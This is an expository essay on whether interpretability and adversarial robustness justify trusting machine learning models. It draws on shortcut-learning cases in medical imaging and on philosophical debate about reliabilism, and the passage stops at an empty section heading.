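# Interpretability and Robustness as Grounds for Trusting Machine Learning Models

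## Trust, spurious features and the two proposed remedies

Researchers have proposed interpretability and adversarial robustness as reasons to trust a machine learning model. A model is interpretable to the degree that a person can understand what it uses to reach its outputs. It is adversarially robust if it stays accurate when someone makes small changes to its input that are meant to cause errors. Both proposals respond to a weakness in how developers usually judge a model, which is by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that it did not see in training. A model can score well on the test set while using the wrong part of the input.

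*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports on two image classifiers that identified horses with excellent accuracy in the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection. A method that marks the most influential parts of a picture showed that one classifier, a neural network, used the horse and its rider. The other relied mainly on a source tag, a line of text giving the photograph's origin, which happened to appear on horse photographs in that collection. The test photographs carried the same tags as the training photographs, so the accuracy score did not reveal the problem.

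Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that careful examination showed Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. In machine learning, a model's reliance on spurious features is now called "Clever Hans behaviour" or "shortcut learning", and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists several other names.

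### What it means to trust a model

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from a sociological account of trust between people. One person trusts another if she believes that the other will act in her interest and she accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. The vulnerability is essential. A loan officer who uses an automated credit score can trust it because the score might be wrong and a wrong score costs money. Someone who asks a model a question whose answer she already knows takes no risk, so whatever she feels about the model is not trust.

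Trust also always concerns a particular stated behaviour that the user counts on, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. The contract may be that a system's diagnoses are correct, or that it keeps patients' data private, and a user can sensibly trust a model on one and distrust it on the other. The contract also includes the context, since a medical classifier may do well on patients who resemble those in its training data and badly on everyone else.

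Even trust in a model's correctness can mean more than trust in its overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier that chooses between two labels is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, and an explanation reveals that it does much better on some kinds of case than on others. The explanation does not change the model's accuracy, but it gives the user a pattern she can trust to separate the cases the model handles well from those it handles badly.

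A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, regardless of what anyone believes. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues test for this by asking whether the user's trust would change if the model's ability to keep the contract changed. If an attractive interface produced the trust, making the model worse would not reduce it, so the trust is unwarranted. Experimenters can apply the test by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and warranted distrust is useful because it lets people work with an imperfect model.

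The two horse classifiers show that whether trust is warranted depends on the contract. Suppose a user trusts the tag reader because of its test score. If the contract is accuracy on photographs from the same collection, her trust is warranted, because a worse model would have scored lower and she would have trusted it less. If the contract is recognising horses in photographs from anywhere, her trust is not warranted, because the neural network would do this much better and yet she would trust it about as much, given its similar test score.

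Warranted trust is easy to confuse with appropriate trust. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found many competing definitions of appropriate trust in the 65 papers they reviewed. They call trust appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. A shopper who trusts an online shop because its website looks polished has appropriate trust if the shop happens to be honest. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would have trusted a dishonest shop with the same website. Appropriate reliance means following a model's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Because reliance is behavior rather than belief, experimenters can count it directly.

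This account treats trust as a relation between one user and one model, which not everyone accepts. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), for example, describes people as trusting whole arrangements of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms. Jacovi and colleagues set aside trust in a model's developers, which they class as trust between people, but their narrower notion has the advantage of being testable in experiments.

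### Seeing the reasoning and testing the behaviour

Jacovi and colleagues name two causes of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the model decides, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user has to understand the model's actual reasoning, and that reasoning has to match her prior beliefs about how to reason well on the task. Someone with no medical knowledge can follow every branch of a small diagnostic flow chart and gain no intrinsic trust from it, because she doesn't know which questions a good diagnosis requires. But modest beliefs can be enough. A user who knows little about a task may still be sure that the number of commas in a text should not decide the answer.

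Extrinsic trust comes from observing what the model does, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, the model's record in use, or its results on test sets. The user is also trusting the evaluation, so a model should be able to pass it only if the model can satisfy the contract. The horse photographs don't meet this condition for any contract that covers images outside the collection, because a model can pass by reading the tag.

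Interpretability mainly serves intrinsic trust, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest that explanation may be uniquely suited to producing it in general users. Robustness testing serves extrinsic trust, and they mention adversarial robustness among the contracts for which developers can build specialised test sets. But neither pairing is exact. When an engineer inspects an explanation and vouches for the model, the public's resulting trust is extrinsic because it depends on the engineer's word. Training a model to be robust, unlike testing its robustness, changes the model, so it can make the model more trustworthy before anyone decides whether to trust it.

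### Core features, spurious features and distribution shift

A core feature is a property of the input that is relevant to the right answer, such as an animal's shape. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier, for which the car's body is a causal cue and the highway behind it is a spurious one.

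*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) contains a compact formal version. Split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and write $y$ for the quantity to predict. Then

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}},$$

where $\perp$ stands for statistical independence and the bar for "given". In words, the spurious part carries information about the answer during training that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries no such information. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, use a stricter definition, on which the spurious features add nothing to the core ones even in training. On their version, a model that had learned the core features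 perfectly would have no reason to look at the background. A model that reads the core features imperfectly has a reason on either version.

*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, notes that many attributes may correlate with a label in the training data, but a trained model may rely on only some of them. Finding a suspicious pattern in a dataset therefore does not show that a model uses it.

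Spurious features reduce a model's accuracy under distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. A well-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Suppose that in a similar dataset, 95% of wolf photographs show snow and 95% of dog photographs show grass. A classifier that uses only the ground to tell the animals apart scores 95% on a test set with the same proportions. The same classifier scores 50% on a set where snow and grass are equally common behind both animals, and zero on photographs of dogs in snow.

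Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error, and Ye and colleagues explain that this objective does not distinguish spurious attributes from others. If a spurious attribute correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn, training favours it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a small artificial problem in which a spurious feature competes with the real signal. In that problem, the spurious feature always comes to dominate when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

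### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model err. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. The attack budget, $\varepsilon$, limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one feature, so a budget of 4/255 lets each colour value in an image change by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm measures total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change within the budget.

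Adversarial training tries to produce it directly. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss $L$, a measure of error, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimise the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[W_{\theta}(x,y)\big], \qquad\text{where}\qquad W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta).$$

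In the formula, $W$ is the worst loss on a single example, meaning the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ after the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that makes the loss as large as possible. Training aims to find model parameters $\theta$ that make these worst-case losses small on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, the training program calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the image back if it has left the allowed set, and repeats. It then updates the parameters on the altered image and goes on to the next batch.

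If the worst-case loss is small on every input, no allowed change can fool the model. But the search only approximates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly. This suggests that much worse changes are rare or hard to find, but does not rule them out. Against their strongest attacks, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The guarantee also covers only changes within $\mathcal{S}$, and replacing the whole background of a photograph is a far larger change than any of these budgets allows.

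Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, connect adversarial examples to what models learn. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$, meaning that on average it points towards the right label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

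$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to $x$. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition.

To see how the reversal works, suppose a faint grid runs through every photograph, 2 brightness steps above its surroundings in pictures of wolves and 2 steps below in pictures of dogs. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4 steps can darken the grid in a wolf picture from +2 to −2, so that it indicates a dog. Snow may be 100 steps brighter than grass, so a change of 4 steps barely affects that difference.

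Real datasets contain useful features that small changes can reverse. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained a network so that only these features could help it. It detected pneumonia in ordinary test images with 81.62% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The main kinds of interpretability method

Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree, which is a series of questions about the input that leads to an answer. Others need a post hoc explanation, an account of the trained model's behaviour produced by a separate method. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map like the one that exposed the source tag. Concept methods test for the influence of a nameable concept, such as stripes or the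 sound of wind. Training-example ranking identifies the training examples that contributed most to a particular output. Researchers can also analyse a network's internal activations, its intermediate values, by examining one unit at a time or by training a second, small model to extract information from them.

These methods compute their answers in quite different ways, but all of them need to be faithful, meaning that the explanation matches what the model actually computes. Faithfulness is hardly an issue for a small decision tree, which is its own explanation, but it is always an issue for post hoc explanations because a convincing heat map can be wrong about the model.

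### The two arguments in steps

The case for interpretability as a ground for trust runs as follows.

1. A model can score well on test data by relying on spurious features, and the score does not reveal this when the test data contain the same correlations.
2. An interpretability method shows a person, faithfully, which features the model relies on.
3. The person can tell which of those features are spurious.
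4. She acts on what she sees, by rejecting the model, limiting its use or having it repaired.
5. The trust that remains after inspection therefore depends on what the model actually uses, and so is warranted.

Step 2 is a claim about methods, while steps 3 and 4 are claims about people, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) supports step 2. The experimenters built datasets with five spurious correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. A concept method clearly identified three of the four, described the fourth too vaguely (as a continuous sound, when the cue was wind), and raised no false alarms. But the experimenters knew which correlations they had planted, whereas a user at step 3 has the harder job of looking for a problem that nobody has described to her.

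The case for robustness goes by a different route.

1. Models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on non-robust features.
2. Non-robust features are spurious.
3. Adversarial training stops a model from relying on non-robust features.
4. The model then relies on core features instead.
5. An adversarially robust model will therefore also hold up under distribution shift, and its accuracy under attack is a ground for trusting it.

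Few papers state the whole chain of reasoning, but many state parts of it. Mądry and colleagues take adversarial examples to show that models do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. *CausalAdv* (2021) attributes an important part of models' vulnerability to these examples to spurious correlations between labels and style. A survey, *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), writes "non-robust features, a.k.a. spurious features".

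Step 1 holds for many adversarial examples but not all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. Step 3 has more support. In the small artificial networks of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training discarded exactly the features the experimenters had made non-robust, even in settings where ordinary training discarded none.

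Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on non-robust features, which look like noise to people. If they are right, steps 2 and 3 of the interpretability argument cannot both succeed for an ordinary network, and robust training might have to come first.

### Why spurious and non-robust are different distinctions

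Steps 2 and 4 of the robustness argument treat two distinctions as one. Whether a feature is spurious depends on its relation to the right answer, while whether it is non-robust depends on how large a change it takes to reverse it. A feature can be spurious, non-robust, both or neither, as these examples from a classifier of wolves and dogs show.

| | Hard to reverse within the attack budget (robust) | Easy to reverse within the attack budget (non-robust) |
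|---|---|---|
| **Core** | The animal's shape | A faint texture in the fur that really does differ between the two animals |
| **Spurious** | A snowy background | Faint sensor noise from the camera behind most of the wolf pictures |

Step 2 works only if features like the faint fur texture are rare. This is difficult to check because people generally cannot recognise non-robust features when they see them, so they cannot tell by looking whether a given one has anything to do with the animal. How models behave under distribution shift gives some indirect evidence. Mouton and colleagues found that models trained only on non-robust features usually lost most of their accuracy when the test images had blur, noise or altered contrast. This shows that the features are fragile, but a fragile feature may still be a real sign of disease.

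Step 4 holds only if cases like the snowy background are rare, but Moayeri and colleagues, who dispute the step, describe backgrounds as a ubiquitous spurious correlation in images. Adversarial training penalises a model for using features that an attacker can reverse within the allowed perturbation. An attacker limited to 4 brightness steps cannot turn snow into grass, so the training does not penalise the model for using the background.

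## Cases of medical and image models relying on the wrong features

Many of the documented cases come from medicine, partly because the way hospital staff take an image often correlates with how ill the patient is. Most of the studies below report an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

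### Testing at another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

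The network's score of 0.931 on the combined test set was misleading, and it exceeded the Indiana score largely because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Radiologists' reports indicated it in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked each image by its hospital would score 0.861 on the combined test set. Such a rule can't distinguish between images from the same hospital, and the network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It therefore did no worse in Indiana than at either of those hospitals.

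A second network, trained only to recognise which hospital an image came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

To test whether pneumonia models exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on test images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is better evidence than the original performance gap, because only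 the spurious correlation changed. However, the Indiana results are imprecise because the images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Early COVID-19 detectors had even worse training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset. All of its positive images came from a collection of journal figures and web pictures, and all of its negative images came from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources also separated positives from negatives. Models trained on this dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did badly on images from elsewhere. Using simpler models did not close the gap, and neither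 did counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

### Rebalancing the test set

Data from a single hospital can sometimes show that a model relies on the wrong features. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then changed which patients without fractures were in the test set. When these patients matched the fracture patients in age and sex, the AUC was 0.76. Matching on symptoms and body mass as well reduced it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, reduced it to 0.52, about the level of guessing. The scanner's model could be identified almost perfectly from the X-rays.

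This model was weak, which limits how far the result applies to other models. It summarised each image in ten numbers derived from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on another group's hip fracture model, which first cropped the image to the joint and kept far more detail. That model scored 0.99 with or without matching, although fewer recorded variables were available to match on.

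Whether this reliance is a fault depends on how the model is used. A model that works alone may reasonably use every clue in the image, including clues to the patient's age. But a doctor who treats the model's score as independent evidence, and then adds what she knows about the patient, counts some of the same information twice. In a simulation of this, combining the image score with patient data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model trained on both together reached 0.86.

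Cancer pathology models can also rely on the wrong features. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* describes a University of Warwick analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples. Models that seemed to detect mutations in the BRAF gene could instead be using signs of another tumour characteristic that often occurs alongside them. Accuracy fell substantially when the team tested models within subgroups, such as only the tumours with that characteristic. On some tasks the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for the tumour grade that pathologists already assign.

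### Explaining the trained model

Tests on outside or rebalanced data show that a model has a problem, but they are worse at showing which part of the image causes it. DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with heat maps, which often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows and image edges. They also used a network that redraws a negative X-ray to look positive and vice versa. It changed many of the same features, but it also changed the cloudiness of the lungs, so the data contained real signs of disease that a model could learn.

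They then swapped the markers between images. In one pair, this multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Very few of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

A similar check showed that the horse classifier relied on the source tag, which appeared on only about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag stopped the model from classifying those photographs as horses, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The collection had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tags.

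*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* also reports a fault in the neural network that had relied on the horse and rider. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make a picture square, since the borders of aeroplane photographs are mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this, although the heat maps showed it. They found it only after a program grouped the heat maps into clusters, one of which looked odd.

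A newer case involves a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, all of which were negative, but was only 75.2% accurate on images collected from journals and the web, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the negatives. An explanation method for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP treated two COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had writing on them. This flaw was in the foundation model, so other classifiers built on it could inherit it.

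Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, examined small open models that take both images and text, and asked them whether skin lesions were malignant. Their method tests about 20,000 common English words plus medical terms. A separate model scores how well each word fits each image, and a regression uses these scores to find a direction $v_k$ in the tested model's internal activations that corresponds to word $k$. The importance of the word is then

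$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\langle \nabla_{a_i} S(a_i),\, v_k \big\rangle,$$

where $a_i$ are the activations for image $i$ and $S$ is the log-probability of the answer "malignant". In words, $\psi_k$ measures how much the answer changes, on average, when the activations move slightly in the direction of the word.

Among the highest-ranking words were "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots on the skin). The images that best matched these words showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, rather than tattoos or purpura. Such ink suggests that a doctor was already suspicious. Consistent with the ranking, adding ink dots to artificial pictures of skin raised the predicted probability of malignancy. When the prompt included worked examples, the effect disappeared for light skin but remained for dark skin. A model's reliance on a spurious feature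 can therefore depend on the prompt and the patient's skin tone, so a single inspection may miss it.

One of the models also gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face or scalp. It is harder to tell whether this is a wrong feature to rely on, since a lesion's location can be relevant to the diagnosis.

### Reading the model directly

In the 1990s, a project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. But another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma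 a lower risk of death.

Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Using a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to send home would deprive these patients of the care that lowered their death rate. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they did not know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

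Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that is both accurate and readable:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one attribute, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of attributes. The function $g$ converts a probability to a scale on which these effects add up. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that researchers on the original project had not noticed. A doctor can delete or redraw any of these curves without retraining the model.

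Asthma is relevant to a patient's risk, unlike a source tag, which is a spurious feature. But the model used asthma in the wrong direction for the decision it was meant to support.

### How the discoveries compare

| Model | Original result | After a change of data or input | Feature at fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Zech and colleagues) | AUC 0.931 | AUC 0.815 in Indiana | Signs of the hospital | Outside data |
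| COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | High | Half of performance lost | Markers, patient's position | Outside data, then heat maps |
| Hip fracture (Badgeley and colleagues) | AUC 0.78 | AUC 0.52 on matched patients | Scanner and other variables | Rebalanced test set |
| COVID-19 (Kauffmann and colleagues) | 88.6% accuracy | 75.2% on one source | Writing on the image | Scores by source, explanation method |
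| Horses (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*) | Excellent accuracy | Tagged car became "horse" | Source tag | Heat map |
| Skin lesions (Janizek and colleagues) | Varied with prompt and skin type | Ink raised the predicted risk | Ink markings | Concept method |
| Pneumonia deaths (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC 0.857 | No outside test | Asthma as protective | Readable model |

Researchers made some of these discoveries partly by chance. They found the asthma rule because the project happened to train a readable model alongside the neural networks. Zech and colleagues learned only by looking through images afterwards that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with black and white reversed. A network could already distinguish these X-rays from the ward's with perfect accuracy, and pneumonia was less common in the emergency department's images.

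Testing a model on data from other hospitals may not expose a spurious feature that is the same everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if men and women have different rates of COVID-19, a model can use a patient's sex as a shortcut at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may do well on images from any hospital and still fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. Outside testing would probably not have exposed the asthma pattern either, if the other hospital also gave asthmatic patients intensive care.

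A model can also perform worse at a new hospital for reasons other than relying on the wrong features. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Over a different set of diseases, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. At Stanford, the same network detected only 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. It still generally gave patients with fluid higher scores than those without, but the cut-off score chosen at the NIH did not suit the Stanford images.

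The same study found that heat maps added little to the detection of individual errors. In the cases above, researchers used explanations to audit a model as a whole, but hospitals might also want to show a heat map with each diagnosis so that doctors can spot the wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether errors could be identified from how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the model's own confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC. For one network, concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the first hospital made detection worse at the second.

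None of these reports measures how often models rely on the wrong features. They show that this happens in models with good test scores, and that explanations have sometimes revealed it. The published cases may not reflect how common the fault is, because a team that searches for spurious features and finds none has little to publish, and a team that searches badly may miss them without knowing. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models, but these were all variations on one design, chosen to represent those in dozens of studies, so the audit was not a survey. The other group's hip fracture model, which passed the matching test, is a rare published case in which a search found no spurious features.

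### Whether adversarial robustness would have helped

Judging by the size of the features, a robustness test with the usual small perturbation budget would have missed most of these faults, and adversarial training would have left them in place. Source tags, metal tokens and ink dots have strong contrast, so changes within that budget are too small to remove them, as they are for snow and grass. Asthma is a yes-or-no entry in a patient's record. A budget too small to flip it has no effect, while one large enough could also flip the entry for cancer, which does raise the risk of death.

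Adversarial training might stop a model from using fainter cues, such as the traces of image processing or compression that Zech and colleagues suspect help identify the hospital, but the metal tokens would remain in the images.

Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares a photograph of a product with photographs of good ones, pixel by pixel. An explanation method showed that the detector relied partly on very fine detail in the irrelevant background. When they switched to resizing software that smooths the image, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. A robustness test could well have revealed this weakness, because the change to the images was so slight. But it would not have identified the background as the cause, and ordinary networks tend to fail such tests even when they use the right part of the image.

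*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its output does not depend on one shortcut, whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or the back. It did better at outside hospitals than a standard model. Despite the similar name, this method differs from adversarial training on altered images because its adversary does not change the image. Developers have to name the feature they want the model to ignore, so someone must first have found it.

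## Arguments over whether trust requires knowing how a model decides

Researchers found some of these faults by testing a model on new data and others by examining how it worked. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a long record of correct answers is enough to trust a model, or whether trust sometimes requires knowing how the model reaches them.

### The case that reliability is enough

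Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this view for computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person if she cannot follow and check all the steps that support its result. Large computations are opaque to everyone, because they have more steps than a human could check.

1. A person is justified in believing a result only if she can check the steps that led to it.
2. No human can check the steps of a large computation.
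3. So nobody is justified in believing its result.

Durán and Formanek reject the first premise. They draw on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine made it by luck.

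In Goldman's theory, the believer needs no evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and expect a researcher who calls a checking method reliable to give reasons. The reasons can form a long chain. For instance, a simulation that starts from random numbers can be no more reliable than its random number generator, so someone has to vouch for the generator as well. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

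Their evidence for reliability comes from four sources: tests of the program against mathematics and measurement, comparison with differently built models, the track record of similar methods, and expert judgement, which they consider weak by itself. They call the comparison of models "robustness analysis", which is unrelated to adversarial robustness. In their example, two very different simulations of a flu epidemic agreed closely on when it would peak, although one predicted infections in 5% to 10% more of the population. Such agreement is weaker evidence in machine learning, because models trained on the same flawed dataset can all learn the same spurious feature.

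*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán's test case is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original score did not come from overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable. He argues that facial traits do not justify believing that someone is a criminal, and that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

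Most readers will accept that verdict, but it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the theory. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time, and this network seemed reliable by that definition. He can answer that reliability is a tendency across an appropriate range of cases, which a score on one collection does not establish. But he rejects the network mainly because it judges people by their faces, which is a fact about what the model uses. Rejecting a model for that reason already involves comparing its features with one's beliefs about the task, as recommended in the argument for interpretability.

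Everyday experience gives reliabilism better support. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They trust the clinical trials and the agencies that approve drugs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that people subject to a model's decisions usually lack the expertise to evaluate its reliability, so developers and the authorities using the model have to show that it is reliable.

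Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is not sufficient for trust. They imagine a simple, open and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donor organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. The example shows that understanding need not increase trust, but it also supports the view that people should know how a model decides before trusting it. Few patients drive red sports cars, so the algorithm's overall record could look excellent, and reading the algorithm would be the quickest way to find the fault.

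When a doctor and a model disagree, reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory cannot yet settle such conflicts. Even if both success rates were known, they would not show who is right about a particular patient, because a model that is better overall may be worse in the cases where the doctor disagrees with it.

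### Doing without interpretability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of justification. Her argument has roughly these steps.

1. "Interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical property amounts to it.
2. People want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination.
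3. There are other ways to achieve those ends.
4. Discussion should therefore concentrate on the ends where possible, because treating interpretability as the goal excludes other solutions.

Krishnan separates causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the same title, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description may be accurate, but it gives no reason to accept the answer. She adds that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

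The best reply concerns her third step. Other methods can detect reliance on spurious features, as tests on outside or rebalanced data did for several medical models, but whoever designs such a test has to decide what to vary. Nobody had a reason to build a test set without the source tags on the horse photographs until a heat map highlighted them. The neuron comparison is also less damaging than it looks, because a causal account of a model can remove a justification that seemed sound, even if it may never justify the model's answers. This happens, for example, when a user learns that the model was relying on a tag.

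### The case that trust requires knowledge

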